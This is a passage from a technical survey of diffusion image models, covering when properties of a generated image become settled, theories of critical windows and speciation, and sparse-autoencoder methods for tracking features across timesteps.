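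Xu, Zhang and Shi note in *Secret Seeds in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that the random seed in image software controls both the initial noise and the noise added at later steps. Repeating a DDPM run with the same seed can therefore reproduce the image, even though the initial noise alone doesn't determine it. If a researcher varied the initial noise but used the same later noise in every run, the sampler would in effect be deterministic, and Proposition 1 would apply.

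A study should also report whether its states come from noised images or from generation, and whether the label describes an existing image or the outcome of a sampling run. For generated states, the matched-noise baseline takes little compute because it needs only the finished images and new noise. If the probe uses activations, the baseline also requires running the denoiser once on each noised image.

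Under a stochastic sampler, each stored label records only one of the outcomes the state could have led to. Resuming the run many times from the same state, with new noise each time, shows how often each outcome occurs. The share of the most common outcome, averaged over states, is the highest accuracy any probe of those states could achieve.

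## When a property of the final image is settled

A property is settled when continued sampling will almost never change it. Resuming a stochastic run many times from the same state tests this directly. The test requires a sampler and a way to label the finished images, but no probe or access to activations.

Researchers can test when a property is settled in two ways. In a noise-and-regenerate experiment, they take a finished image, add forward noise up to timestep t and run the sampler back to a clean image. In a forking experiment, they generate from a seed as far as timestep t, copy the state many times and continue each copy with its own fresh noise. If 100 forks of one state all show a cube, the shape was already settled at that state, but if half of them show spheres, it was still undecided.

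With an exact stochastic sampler, states and final images have the same joint distribution as they do under noising, so both experiments give the same result on average. In both, the original and new images are independent draws from the distribution of final images given the state. Results for a single image can differ, because noising produces a different state each time, whereas forking reuses one. In *Critical windows*, Li and Chen (2024) compare their noise-and-regenerate method with that of Georgiev and colleagues, who reran generation from a state partway through. They expect features to change at lower noise levels in their own method, because the added noise can itself disturb a feature. With an exact sampler, this difference would disappear when averaged over many images.

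Forking is useless with a deterministic sampler, because all the copies turn into the same image. Li and Chen point out that noise-and-regenerate still works, since the noising step is random. But it then measures how often noise moves an image to a state that leads elsewhere. For the two-point dataset of the previous section, where r is the ratio of signal to noise, the chance that the new image matches the original is:

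| r | Stochastic sampler, either experiment | Deterministic, noise-and-regenerate | Deterministic, forking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.5% | 54% | 100% |
| 1 | 77.5% | 84% | 100% |
| 2 | 96.6% | 98% | 100% |

The stochastic figures are lower than the accuracy of the best possible probe, which is 84% at r = 1. That probe always predicts the more likely outcome, but a second run sometimes produces the less likely one. If a state leads to +m in 80% of runs, the best prediction is right 80% of the time, but two runs from that state agree only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

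### From one peak to two

Most theories of settling look for a change in the distribution of noisy images. At high noise the distribution has a single peak, and at low noise it has a peak for each cluster of data. For two equally common points at +m and −m, the density of the noisy state is proportional to

exp(−(x − am)² / 2s²) + exp(−(x + am)² / 2s²)

Its logarithm, apart from a constant, is

−x² / 2s² + log cosh(amx / s²)

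and the second derivative at x = 0 is

(a²m² / s² − 1) / s² = (r² − 1) / s²

When r is below 1, this is negative and the density has a peak at zero, which becomes a minimum between two peaks when r is above 1. The change happens at r = 1, where the standard deviation of the noise equals the distance from the centre to either shrunken point. If each cluster is a bell curve of variance c, the same calculation gives a change at s²/a² = m² − c. If c is at least m², the clusters overlap so much that the density never has two peaks.

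Raya and Ambrogioni instead define the critical time using the drift, which is the average movement of a state under the stochastic sampler. The critical time is when the drift stops pulling nearby states towards the centre and starts pushing them away. They call this change spontaneous symmetry breaking, a term from physics. Each run ends at one point or the other, although the rules of motion are the same for both.

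Causin and Marta (2026), in *Mechanisms of speciation in generative Diffusion Models*, explain why the two definitions disagree. Besides the score, the drift contains an outward push that undoes the forward process's shrinking of the image, so the centre starts to repel states before the density has two peaks. The size of the effect depends on the sampler. With m = 1 and the usual a² + s² = 1, the centre repels states at every noise level under a deterministic sampler. Under a stochastic sampler with the schedule of Ho and colleagues, the definitions give these timesteps:

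| Criterion | a | Timestep | Best prediction of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre starts to repel states | 0.644 | 292 | 80% |
| One density peak becomes two | 0.707 | 259 | 84% |
| Outcome is 99% predictable | 0.919 | 126 | 99% |

Critical times from different papers can be compared only if the papers use the same criterion. Meeting either of the first two criteria doesn't mean that the outcome is settled. The table also weakens Raya and Ambrogioni's claim that the outcome depends almost exclusively on the noise drawn around the critical time. They argue that the drift pulls earlier fluctuations back to the centre, but in their own one-dimensional example, when the centre becomes unstable, the state already predicts the outcome 80% of the time.

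### Estimates for larger datasets

For more than two points, Raya and Ambrogioni assume that the data are centred on zero and that every data point is the same distance R from it. In D dimensions, at least one direction must have become unstable by the time a reaches

√((√(D² + R⁴) − R²) / D)

With D = 1 and R = 1, this again gives 0.644. In higher dimensions it is only a limit, because it comes from the average over all directions, and the first direction to become unstable may do so much earlier.

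They also looked for the change in models trained on five image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and small ImageNet pictures. They started generation at later and later timesteps, each time from ordinary Gaussian noise. As the start moved later, image quality stayed roughly constant, then worsened sharply. A late-start scheme based on this finding improved the FID of a ten-step DDPM sampler on CIFAR-10 from 43.35 to 28.77. A sampler can therefore skip the early steps without harming the images as a group. But FID compares whole sets of images, so the experiment can't show when a given property of one image settles.

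*Dynamical regimes of diffusion models* (Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2024) analyses two spherical bell-shaped clusters and uses the term "speciation" for the moment when a run commits to one of them. Causin and Marta summarize its account as three stages: nearly random motion, commitment to a main class and, in models that memorize, collapse onto a training image. Li and Chen describe the calculation as highly precise but not rigorous. For real data, Biroli and colleagues suggest a shortcut based on covariance. It places speciation at the noise level that hides the principal component, the direction in which the data vary most.

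The shortcut puts speciation at the time when the noise matches the data's variance Λ along the principal component, s²/a² = Λ. For two points, Λ = m², which gives r = 1 exactly. For two clusters of variance c, Λ = m² + c, but the density splits into two peaks at s²/a² = m² − c. This difference hardly matters when the clusters are far apart relative to their width. However, a dataset with a single cluster also has a principal component, so the shortcut can give a speciation time for data that never split.

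Real images have categories within categories, such as breeds of dog. Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart modelled this with strings of symbols from a random grammar, in which each high-level symbol expands into several lower-level ones. According to Li and Chen, the three researchers computed the exact denoiser for this model, added noise to strings and regenerated them, and found a narrow range of noise levels where the outcome changed. Their formula for the position of this range relies on an approximation from physics. They also added noise to real images, regenerated them, and compared an image classifier's activations on the original and regenerated versions, using different layers to represent high- and low-level features.

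### Critical windows

Li and Chen replaced such approximations with proofs. Suppose we take pictures of brown cats, add noise and regenerate them. With a little noise the results are still brown cats, and with a lot they could be anything. At intermediate noise levels, there may be a range where the results are cats of every colour, in their usual proportions. This range starts where noised brown cats become nearly indistinguishable from noised cats in general, and ends where noised cats begin to overlap with noised pictures of other things.

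They illustrate this with four clusters on a line, at −15,100, −14,900, 14,900 and 15,100, each with a standard deviation of 1. At high noise levels, the added noise also has a standard deviation of about 1. Neighbouring clusters are 200 apart, so they start to merge when a is about 1/200. The two pairs are 29,800 apart and merge only when a is about 1/29,800. Between these two values of a, a regenerated point stays in its original pair but can land in either cluster of that pair.

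Their theorem requires each cluster to be strongly log-concave, which means that it has one peak and falls away at least as fast as some bell curve. It also limits the size and smoothness of the score, and its error bound gets worse in higher dimensions. Li, Karan and Chen (2025), in *Blink of an eye*, removed all these conditions. They measure the difference between two distributions by total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that they give to any event. Suppose that at some noise level the noised brown cats differ from the noised cats by at most ε, and the noised cats differ from everything else by at least 1 − ε². Then the regenerated images differ from the cat distribution by at most

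ε (1 + max(1, W) / √2)

where W is the ratio of non-cats to cats in the data. With ε = 0.05 and equal numbers of each, the limit is 0.085.

In the proof, replacing the brown cats with all cats changes the starting states by at most ε, and running the same sampler on both can't increase that difference. The remaining error comes from noised cats that the sampler turns into something else. The overlap between noised cats and noised images of other things limits how often this happens. The proof doesn't rely on the noise being Gaussian, so it also applies to other samplers that reverse a gradual loss of information.

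The theorem holds for any data, but it is vacuous if the required range is empty, and real categories aren't guaranteed to separate in the right order. The proven windows can also be wide. For two bell-shaped clusters of variance 1 centred at +μ and −μ, Li and colleagues place the window around the point where a times the length of μ equals 1, with a width that doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. For ε = 0.05, however, that product has to fall from 5.3 to 0.025, a factor of about 210, while a falls by a factor of only about 160 over the whole schedule of Ho and colleagues. The bound locates the centre of the transition, but at this precision it doesn't prove that the transition is short.

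Experiments suggest that some properties of the image are settled within a short range of steps. Li and Chen generated 250 pictures of cars with Stable Diffusion 2.1, using 500 steps, then noised and regenerated each one. They used CLIP to label the background, size and colour. Agreement with the original background fell by 25% between steps 480 and 490, and agreement on size fell by 15% between steps 470 and 490. Agreement on colour fell more gradually, mainly between steps 450 and 470. Li and Chen conclude that the background and size settle before the colour. In portraits of laboratory technicians, agreement on gender fell from over 80% to about 50% between steps 80 and 84.

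CLIP chose among only three labels for each feature of the cars, and two for gender, so even unrelated pictures would often agree. The position of each drop is therefore more informative than the level of agreement. The theory assumes separate categories, and Li and Chen note that it doesn't cover properties that vary continuously, such as the exact shade of a car.

### When the peaks don't match the classes

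Each noisy state could have come from many clean images. Causin and Marta show that, for any dataset, a peak in the density can appear or change into a valley only where the variance of those images, in the direction where they differ most, equals s²/a². In the two-point example, the possible clean values at x = 0 are +m and −m with equal probability, so their variance is m², which again gives r = 1.

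The two-point example is also misleading because its peak splits symmetrically. Causin and Marta show that such a split requires data with an exact mirror symmetry. Without that symmetry, the old peak typically survives and a new one appears some distance away, with a dip between them.

They tested this on pairs of classes from Fashion-MNIST, using 1,000 pictures per class and reducing each picture to 30 numbers. The dataset was small enough for them to compute the score exactly. Near the threshold, the height of the new peak above the pass grew as the distance from the threshold raised to the power 1.5, as the theory predicts for a separate peak. When they added mirror images of the data, a single peak split in two and the exponent was 2.

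For trousers and sneakers, the two peaks matched the classes fairly well. Sneakers made up 82% of the likely clean images at one peak and 26% at the other. For pullovers and coats, both peaks were mixtures. Coats made up 60% of one and 40% of the other. The density had first separated along a direction in which coats differ from one another, nearly at right angles to the line between the average pullover and the average coat. A researcher therefore can't use the first new peak to determine when a label is settled, because the label may depend on a later change.

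Small errors in a trained denoiser can have a large effect on the threshold. Causin and Marta trained six small networks on the trouser and sneaker data. Two of them had errors of 4% to 5% in the score at the threshold, yet their densities never formed a second peak in the tested range, from a third of the exact threshold to three times it. The errors lay mainly along the direction that separates the classes. Errors at right angles to that direction had almost no effect on the threshold.

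All these results describe the density at a fixed noise level. Causin and Marta leave open how changes in the density relate to the path of an individual run. Forking a run would answer that question more directly.

| Theory | Data it assumes | What it locates |
|---|---|---|
| Raya and Ambrogioni | Finite set of points, centred and equally far from the centre | Centre starts to repel states |
| Biroli and colleagues | Two spherical bell-shaped clusters | Run commits to a cluster |
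| Sclocchi and colleagues | Strings from a random grammar | Regenerated string loses its high-level symbol |
| Li and Chen | Mixture of strongly log-concave clusters | Range of noise levels that preserves a category |
| Li and colleagues | Any mixture, if its groups merge at different noise levels | The same range, with a simpler bound |
| Causin and Marta | Any data whose density changes along one direction at a time | Number of peaks changes |

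### Image generation as filtering

Franzese, Martini and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Abstractions in Generative Diffusion Models*, connect these dynamics to what a probe might find. They start from the hidden factors behind an image, such as the shape of an object and the colour of the floor. Their mathematics comes from nonlinear filtering, which engineers use to estimate something they can't observe directly, such as an aircraft's position, from a stream of noisy measurements.

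In a filtering problem, the hidden factors X affect a measurement Y through a function H:

change in Y = H(Y, X, time) × (length of time step) + fresh noise

The filter maintains a running estimate, which is a probability distribution over X, and updates it after each measurement. During image generation X isn't available, since no scene exists yet. Franzese and colleagues prove that a stochastic diffusion sampler can still be written as a filter, with the noisy image as the measurement. At each step, the latest noisy image updates the running estimate, and the average of H over that estimate then determines how the image changes. For an ordinary diffusion model, computing this average amounts to computing the clean estimate.

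They also prove that the running estimate keeps all the information the run has revealed so far about the hidden factors. The average generally loses some of this information, as in the earlier door example, where two possible colours blur into one.

Franzese and colleagues argue that this explains why researchers can read scene properties from a denoiser's activations. On their account, the network implicitly forms a running estimate and then averages over it. The proof doesn't establish this, because it describes only the output of an exact denoiser, and a network could compute the same output without representing a distribution over shapes or colours at any layer. The filtering view makes it plausible that probes will find such factors, but researchers need to run the probes to find out.

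The theory also gives a formula for the mutual information between a noisy state and a factor Y. Let c be the clean estimate from the noisy image alone, let c_Y be the clean estimate when the true value of Y is also known, and let g stand for a²/s² at each noise level. If the run starts from pure noise,

I(x_t; Y) = ½ ∫ E‖c − c_Y‖² dg, from g = 0 to g = a_t² / s_t²

The result is in nats, and dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits. Information about a factor builds up at the noise levels where knowing the factor would change the clean estimate. In the two-point dataset, knowing the sign gives the clean value exactly, so the integrand is the squared error of the clean estimate. Integrating to r = 1 gives the 0.49 bits mentioned earlier.

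Franzese and colleagues infer from this that a factor affecting many pixels, such as the colour of a wall, becomes apparent early because it changes the clean estimate a lot. Local details, they infer, become apparent later, because knowing one helps little while the larger features around it are still uncertain. The formula describes outcomes under a stochastic sampler but not under a deterministic one, where the information is constant by Proposition 1.

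### Probes, information and forks on the same factors

To test the theory, Franzese and colleagues used Shapes3D, a set of computer-drawn 64 × 64 pictures, each showing one object in a room. The drawing program supplies exact labels for six factors: the hues of the floor, wall and object (ten values each), shape (four), scale (eight) and orientation (15). They trained a U-Net on the pictures without using the labels, and measured each factor in three ways.

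For the probes, they noised real pictures to 11 levels and trained linear classifiers on 162 sets of activations at each level. They used 246 pictures for training, 150 for validation and 371 for testing. For mutual information, they trained a second denoiser that sometimes received all the labels, sometimes one and sometimes none, and approximated the integral using 999 points. For forking, they started from ten seeds, ran a stochastic sampler to a chosen point and continued 100 copies of each state. A classifier labelled the finished pictures, and the entropy of its labels measured how much they varied across the copies, with zero meaning that all 100 received the same label.

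Floor hue, wall hue and shape emerged earlier than the other factors. Probe accuracy and mutual information were high at the noise level where the forks stopped differing. In one example, four forks from a state that still looked quite noisy all produced pictures with the same shape and the same three hues, but the object's size and orientation varied. At high noise, probes on the activations succeeded, but a linear probe on the raw noisy picture failed.

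Agreement among the three methods is weaker evidence than it would be if they were all independent. Under an exact stochastic sampler, the average entropy across forks equals H(Y) − I(x_t; Y), so the mutual information and forking curves estimate the same quantity. Their agreement shows that the estimates are reasonable and that the trained sampler is close to exact, but it doesn't independently confirm that the network represents anything.

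Only the probes examine activations. They show what a linear rule can read, while forking shows the most that any probe could predict. The difference between the two would show how much available information the linear probes miss, but Franzese and colleagues compare the curves by eye and don't report its size. They also use noised real pictures for the probes but states from generation for the forks, and ten seeds give only ten states at each point. They report no untrained-network baseline for the probes.

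The order of the factors also has more than one possible explanation. Wall and floor hue cover many pixels, which fits the theory, but the factors also differ in how many values they have. Orientation has 15 closely spaced values, while shape has only four. A fine distinction would settle late even if it affected a large area. Reducing every factor to two well-separated values would better isolate the effect of area.

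Within these limits, the experiment indicates that, for simple factors under a stochastic sampler, a property tends to become linearly readable at about the same noise level at which it becomes settled. In this setting, readability can therefore be used as a rough sign that a property is settled, but forking remains the direct test.

### Distant context in diffusion transformers

In *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for a link between when an image's properties are settled and the attention layers of two transformers: DiT-XL, which generates ImageNet pictures from a class label, and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. They proposed that a patch of fur can be restored from its surroundings once it is clear that the animal is a dog, but that restoring it earlier requires information from the whole picture.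 In physics, the point where local information stops being enough is called a nonlocality transition.

The conditioning gap is the difference between the denoiser's score with a class label or prompt and its score without one. The locality gap is the difference between the ordinary score and the score when each image token can attend only to image tokens within a fixed radius. In DiT-XL, both gaps were largest near t = 0.2, on a scale where t = 1 is pure noise. In Stable Diffusion 3, both were concentrated near t = 1.

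Zhang and colleagues then added noise to pictures and regenerated them without labels or prompts. The regenerated picture began to change class at about t = 0.5 in DiT-XL and very close to t = 1 in Stable Diffusion 3. The models use different noise schedules and picture sizes, so these values don't by themselves show that one model preserves the class better.

The two measures disagree for DiT-XL. Generation runs from t = 1 to t = 0, so the gaps peak after the class has normally settled. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as inefficiency, with the model using the label and distant context when it no longer needs them, but the gap also peaks late for an exact denoiser. In the two-point dataset with m = 1, the typical difference between the scores with and without the label is largest at about r = 1.7, when the outcome is already 96% predictable. The score gap equals the gap between clean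 estimates multiplied by a/s², which magnifies small differences at low noise. The gap between clean estimates is largest at the start of generation.

The same factor multiplies the locality gap, so the two gaps may peak together partly because of the units they are measured in. Measuring both gaps as differences between clean estimates would test this.

The regenerated pictures are better evidence. When Zhang and colleagues limited the attention radius, the class began to change at a different noise level than in the full model, and the two levels moved closer together as the radius grew. Distant context therefore affects whether the model can restore the class. The size of this effect is less certain, because information can still cross the picture over several layers of local attention, and neither model had been trained with restricted attention. Some of the errors may come from running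 the network in an unfamiliar condition. Retraining it with local attention would rule that out.

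## Whether a feature at one timestep is the same feature at another

Forking may show that by the middle of a run the final image is set to contain a wheel, but not how the network represents the wheel before and after that point. Tracing the representation requires matching features at one timestep with features at another. Suppose a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds a direction that responds to wheels at low noise. At high noise, the same direction might respond to any large round shape, or to nothing recognizable. The denoiser uses the same weights at every timestep, which is some reason to expect the direction to keep its meaning. But most denoisers also use the timestep to rescale and shift their activations, and their input changes from almost pure noise to an almost finished picture.

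### Three tests that can disagree

Researchers can compare two features by their directions, by the images that activate them, or by what happens to the output when they change them. These tests can give different answers. Imagine a layer with only two channels, and pictures of a bicycle, a car, a plate and a dog:

| Noise | Channel | Active for | Effect of raising it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | Bicycle, car, plate | Adds a round object |
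| High | 2 | Bicycle, car | Adds a vehicle |
| Low | 1 | Bicycle, car | Adds spokes to round objects |
| Low | 2 | Plate | Adds a painted rim |

Channel 1 is the wheel feature at low noise, but its match at high noise depends on how features are compared. If they are compared by direction, the match is channel 1, with a cosine similarity of 1. If they are compared by the images that activate them, the match is channel 2, which is active at high noise for exactly the same pictures as channel 1 at low noise, although their directions are at right angles. If they are compared by effect, there is no match, because neither channel adds spokes at high noise.

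The effect test is harder to interpret at low noise, where the layout is usually settled and no edit of ordinary size will add a vehicle, whatever the feature represents. A feature can therefore lose its effect without changing its meaning. Measuring the effect on the model's estimate of the clean image at the same step, instead of on the finished image, would partly avoid this problem.

Every way of training SAEs on more than one timestep makes some assumption about what counts as the same feature.

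### A separate dictionary for each timestep

Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, made the weakest assumption about whether features stay the same across timesteps. They trained separate SAEs for the first, middle and last of 50 DDIM steps in Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 200,000 prompts. The SAEs reconstruct what three cross-attention blocks at or near the bottleneck each add to the activations. Each dictionary has 5,120 features, and training does not link features across dictionaries.

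They instead matched features through labels, which is a version of the image test. After generating images from 40,000 new prompts, they used other models to name and outline the objects. They gave a feature an object's name if the feature's activation map overlapped the object's outline with an IoU above 0.5. For each feature, they then averaged the Word2Vec vectors of its names, which place words with similar uses close together. Two features at different timesteps match if their averages are similar.

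They also used the labels to predict the layout of the finished image. For each noun in a prompt, they marked the grid positions where the most active features had labels similar to the noun. On 5,000 test prompts, bottleneck features from the first step gave a mean IoU of about 0.26 with the object outlines in the finished images, although the model's estimate of the clean image at that step showed nothing recognizable. Accuracy rose by the middle step and then levelled off, partly because the outlines contained errors. Activations from the guidance pass with an empty prompt also gave a rough layout, but less accurately.

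An IoU of 0.26 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Tang and colleagues scored 0.204 on their own images by marking the whole picture as the object. Predicting each object's typical position would be a better baseline here. The later scores are more convincing, but the early result agrees with the supervised probes of Chen and colleagues, who found object outlines readable within the first few steps.

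The features also became more specific during generation. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity between a feature's labels and their average rose from 0.588 at the first step to 0.639 at the middle and 0.664 at the end. The average similarity between different features fell from 0.433 to 0.363 and then 0.344. In one example, the area predicted for "church" included the doors and windows at the middle step but not at the last, apparently because more specific features covered them by then. Some of this trend may come from the labelling method. Early activation maps are rougher, so an early feature can be labelled with the names of several neighbouring objects even if it represents only one of them.

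### The same label, different effects

Tinaz and colleagues also edited the bottleneck features during the early, middle and late parts of generation. To confine an object to one quarter of the image, they added the directions of all features labelled with its name inside that quarter and subtracted them elsewhere. To change the style, they added a single feature's direction across the whole image. They chose features for cartoons, paintings, and sea and sand at the middle step. At the early and late steps, they used the features whose labels matched these most closely.

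| Stage of the edit | Object in requested quarter | Style edit succeeded | Rise in CLIP similarity | Change in image (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Late | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

The first result covers ten kinds of object, and chance is 25%. The other columns describe the style edits, tested on 1,000 prompts. LPIPS measures how different two images look. A style edit counted as a success if it increased the image's CLIP similarity to the concept at all, so even an unrelated change might often succeed. The size of the increase is more informative. The increase was about three times larger in the middle stage than in the others.

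Early style edits rearranged the picture without giving it the intended style, while late ones changed only fine texture. In the middle stage, an attempt to move a book to the top left instead turned a teacup there into a book. Features with the same label therefore had different effects at different stages, which fits the evidence that layout settles before style.

The comparison between stages is somewhat unfair. For the object edits, the strength setting was 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 in the late, so weaker edits may explain some of the later failures. The late stage also covered only a fifth of the run, while the other two covered two fifths each. These differences matter less for style, because early cartoon edits failed at every strength tried.

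The early style edits could also have failed because features were matched wrongly across timesteps. The early "cartoon" feature was chosen because its labels most resembled those of the middle feature, and it may not represent cartoons. The cartoon feature was number 1,722 in all three dictionaries, which is very unlikely to be chance with 5,120 features in each. The SAEs may have started training from the same random weights, in which case the three features may also have similar directions. Comparing the directions would easily test this, but the paper reports only matches by label.

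### One dictionary for every step

Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, fixed the direction instead. They pooled activations from all 50 DDIM steps of a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and trained one SAE per block without telling it the timestep. Their aim was to stop the model from producing unwanted styles or objects. To find the features for a concept, they compared generations with and without it:

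score(i, t) = (feature i's share of all feature activation at t, with the concept) − (its share without the concept)

A feature that supplies 3% of the activation in cartoons and 0.1% in other images has a score of 0.029, the difference between the two. The activations of high-scoring features were then multiplied by a negative number during generation. The SAE also worked in 100-step runs, although it was trained on runs of only 50 steps.

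A pooled dictionary shows when each direction is active. Because the scores are separate for each timestep, they can also show one feature replacing another as the main sign of a concept. They can't show whether the two features represent the same thing in different directions or two different aspects of the concept. In the two-channel example, a pooled SAE could have a single feature for channel 1, and a researcher looking at the images that most activate it across all timesteps would see wheels mixed with plates.

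Pooling also has to cope with changes in the scale and average of the activations. Huang and colleagues correct for these in TIDE by modifying each activation x before it enters the encoder:

x_mod = x · (1 + scale(t)) + shift(t)

A small network computes scale(t) and shift(t) for each channel, and is initialized with the weights the diffusion transformer uses for its time-dependent scaling. If a channel's typical value is 2 at high noise and 10 at low noise, a scale of 4 and a shift of 0 at high noise turn the 2 into 2 × (1 + 4) + 0 = 10. The decoder still has only one direction per feature.

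The correction barely changed the cosine similarity of the reconstructions, but it cut their mean squared error on held-out data by 19%, from 0.0126 to 0.0102. When Huang and colleagues generated images from the reconstructions, the FID of their main model, PixArt, rose from 7.30 to 7.93 with an ordinary SAE but only to 7.45 with TIDE. Their published procedure takes activations from noised real images, so these figures may not show how well the SAE reconstructs activations from actual generation.

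Other papers use similar corrections. *CASL* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) adds a learned vector for the timestep, which shifts the activations without rescaling them. *DifFRACT* (2026) scales and shifts the inputs of transcoders, which are sparse networks that predict an MLP layer's output from its input. The MLP layers in its diffusion model don't receive the timestep directly, but the distribution of their inputs still changes from step to step.

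### Whole runs with the predictable part removed

*Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (Yeung, Poduval and colleagues, 2026) treats a feature as something that extends over the whole run. Its method, ReSAE, records the bottleneck activations of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at six timesteps, from t = 981 to t = 1. This gives a sequence of six activations for each of the 64 grid positions in an image.

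An SAE trained directly on these sequences would spend much of its capacity on content that simply persists. ReSAE avoids this in four steps:

1. Rescale every channel at each timestep to mean 0 and variance 1. Call the results h_0 to h_5.
2. Fit a linear rule, W_i h_{i−1} + b_i, that predicts each activation from the one before.
3. Keep the first activation, and replace each later one with the error of this prediction: r_i = h_i − (W_i h_{i−1} + b_i).
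4. Rescale again, join h_0, r_1, …, r_5 into one list of 7,680 numbers, and train a single SAE on such lists.

No information is lost, because the activations can be rebuilt one after another from h_0 and the prediction errors. What changes is the cost of a mistake. If the SAE's version of h_i is wrong by e_i, its version of r_i is wrong by e_i − W_i e_{i−1}. Leaving out the second rescaling, the two losses are:

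SAE on raw sequences: ‖e_0‖² + ‖e_1‖² + … + ‖e_5‖²

ReSAE: ‖e_0‖² + ‖e_1 − W_1 e_0‖² + … + ‖e_5 − W_5 e_4‖²

Suppose there is one channel, every W_i is 0.9, and new content of size 1 appears at the third timestep. The raw sequence is 0, 0, 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.73, and the prediction errors are 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0. Missing this content adds about 3.0 to the loss on the raw sequence and 1 to the loss on the prediction errors. An SAE trained on raw sequences needs a feature that covers four timesteps, while ReSAE needs one that covers a single change.

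To recover the direction of a ReSAE feature at every timestep, the researcher runs the linear rule forward. If u_i is the feature's part of the list at timestep i, then

d_0 = u_0

d_i = W_i d_{i−1} + u_i

The direction d_i can rotate over time. In the two-channel example, W could map channel 2 at high noise to channel 1 at low noise, and ReSAE could then represent both as one feature. But W captures whatever helps prediction. If pictures with early signs of grass often later contain cows, W may map "grass" partly to "cow", although these are different concepts.

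Assuming that the rescaled activation stays the same from one recorded timestep to the next explained 57% of its variance, and the fitted linear rules explained 67%. Much of the bottleneck activation therefore keeps the same direction across gaps of ten sampler steps, and a linear change accounts for some of the rest.

ReSAE explained less of the variance in the raw activations than an SAE trained on them directly (47% compared with 58%), but more of the variance in the prediction errors (31% compared with 18%). By Yeung and colleagues' main measure, 64% of ReSAE's features acted mainly at one transition between timesteps, compared with 4% of the other SAE's, but that measure uses the same linear rules as ReSAE's training. When they used plain differences between timesteps instead, the figures were 59% and 37%, so ReSAE's advantage remained but was much smaller.

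### Finding when a change entered

Yeung and colleagues then tested whether the features record the timing of a change. For 290 pairs of prompts, such as one about a cat and one about a tiger, they started with the first prompt and switched to the second at one of four steps. A linear classifier had to identify the step from the difference in features between the switched and unswitched runs:

| SAE design | Correct step (chance 25%) |
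|---|---|
| Raw sequences | 31% |
| One pooled dictionary | 35% |
| ReSAE | 45% |
| Separate SAE per timestep, trained on the prediction errors | 63% |

Early switches change the image more, so the size of the difference is a clue to when the switch happened. Scaling all the differences to the same length removed this clue. ReSAE's accuracy then rose to 54%, while that of the SAE trained on raw sequences fell to 27%, close to chance.

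Separate SAEs did best because each of their features belongs to one timestep, so the list of changed features shows when the switch occurred. A high score on this test therefore doesn't show whether a feature keeps its identity over time. ReSAE's advantage is that it identifies fairly well when changes occur, using features that cover the whole run.

On DiT-XL, a classifier using only five features had 62% accuracy with ReSAE and 54% with a TIDE-style SAE in identifying the step at which the class label was switched. The two performed equally well once the size of the change in features was removed. In the TIDE-style SAE, that size alone identified the step 90% of the time.

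Steering did not show whether ReSAE's definition of a feature matches how the network behaves. When edits changed the image by the same amount, ReSAE moved it toward the new prompt about as well as most of the alternatives, including a difference between average activations, which uses no dictionary. ReSAE also needs all six activations before it can compute any feature, so it can't be used to make forecasts during generation.

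### One dictionary across blocks and time

Layers raise the same problem as timesteps, since "wheel" may have one direction early in the network and another later on. Lei and Yao (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained one dictionary of 10,240 features on four attention blocks and all 50 steps of Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL). A small linear adapter for each block first adjusts the activation x. The strength of each feature before sparsification is then, leaving out constant offsets,

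encoder(adapter_b(x)) + p(t) + q(b, t)

Here b is the block. The terms p and q raise or lower each feature's strength by an amount that depends on the time and block, but the feature's output direction is always the same.

SharedSAE left 40.0% of the variance unexplained, compared with 49.2% for four separate SAEs from an earlier project. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the earlier SAEs were made for SDXL-Turbo, which can generate an image in one step, and Lei and Yao ran them in that setting. Conditioning on time made little difference to which features they found for a concept. When they shifted the range of steps used to select the top ten features, the overlap between the two lists (shared features divided by features in either) was 0.735 with time conditioning and 0.720 without it, or roughly eight or nine shared features in both cases.

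The leading features changed over a whole run. The overlap between a concept's top five features and those at the first step fell from 0.746 to 0.485 in the earliest of the four blocks, and it also fell in the other three. For trains, benches, horses and airplanes, some features in the earliest block were active at first and then faded, while others became active later, in a block from the second half of the U-Net. A shared dictionary makes this shift between blocks visible because each feature has the same index in every block. However, training penalized differences between the blocks' average features, so the method itself produces some of the agreement between blocks.

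The designs compare as follows:

| Design | What it holds fixed | What it can discover | What it can't discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs | Nothing across time | Features that exist at only one stage | Which features match, without a further measure |
| Pooled SAE | Direction | When a direction is active | Whether two directions are one concept at different times |
| TIDE | Output direction | The same, with less distortion from changes in scale and average | The same |
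| ReSAE | One strength per feature for the whole run | When content enters, even if its direction later changes linearly | Continuity through nonlinear changes |
| SharedSAE | Output direction in all blocks and steps | Handovers between blocks | Whether blocks would agree without the penalty |

None of these studies applied all three tests of sameness to the same pairs of features. Doing so would require comparing two features' directions and the images that activate them, then editing each feature at its own timestep with equal strength.

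### Larger models

In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs work on FLUX.1, a transformer with 12 billion parameters. At first, more than 99% of the features were dead, meaning that they almost never became active. This happened because the SAE concentrated on the few dozen directions that contained most of the variance in the activations. Rescaling the activations to have equal variance in every direction reduced the share of dead features to below 30%.

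The remaining features were easier to interpret than the network's own neurons, measured by how well a vision-language model recognized new examples of each feature after naming it. Adding a feature's direction could also change the image, but only if the prompt was already related to the feature. For example, adding an anime feature changed the image for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person".

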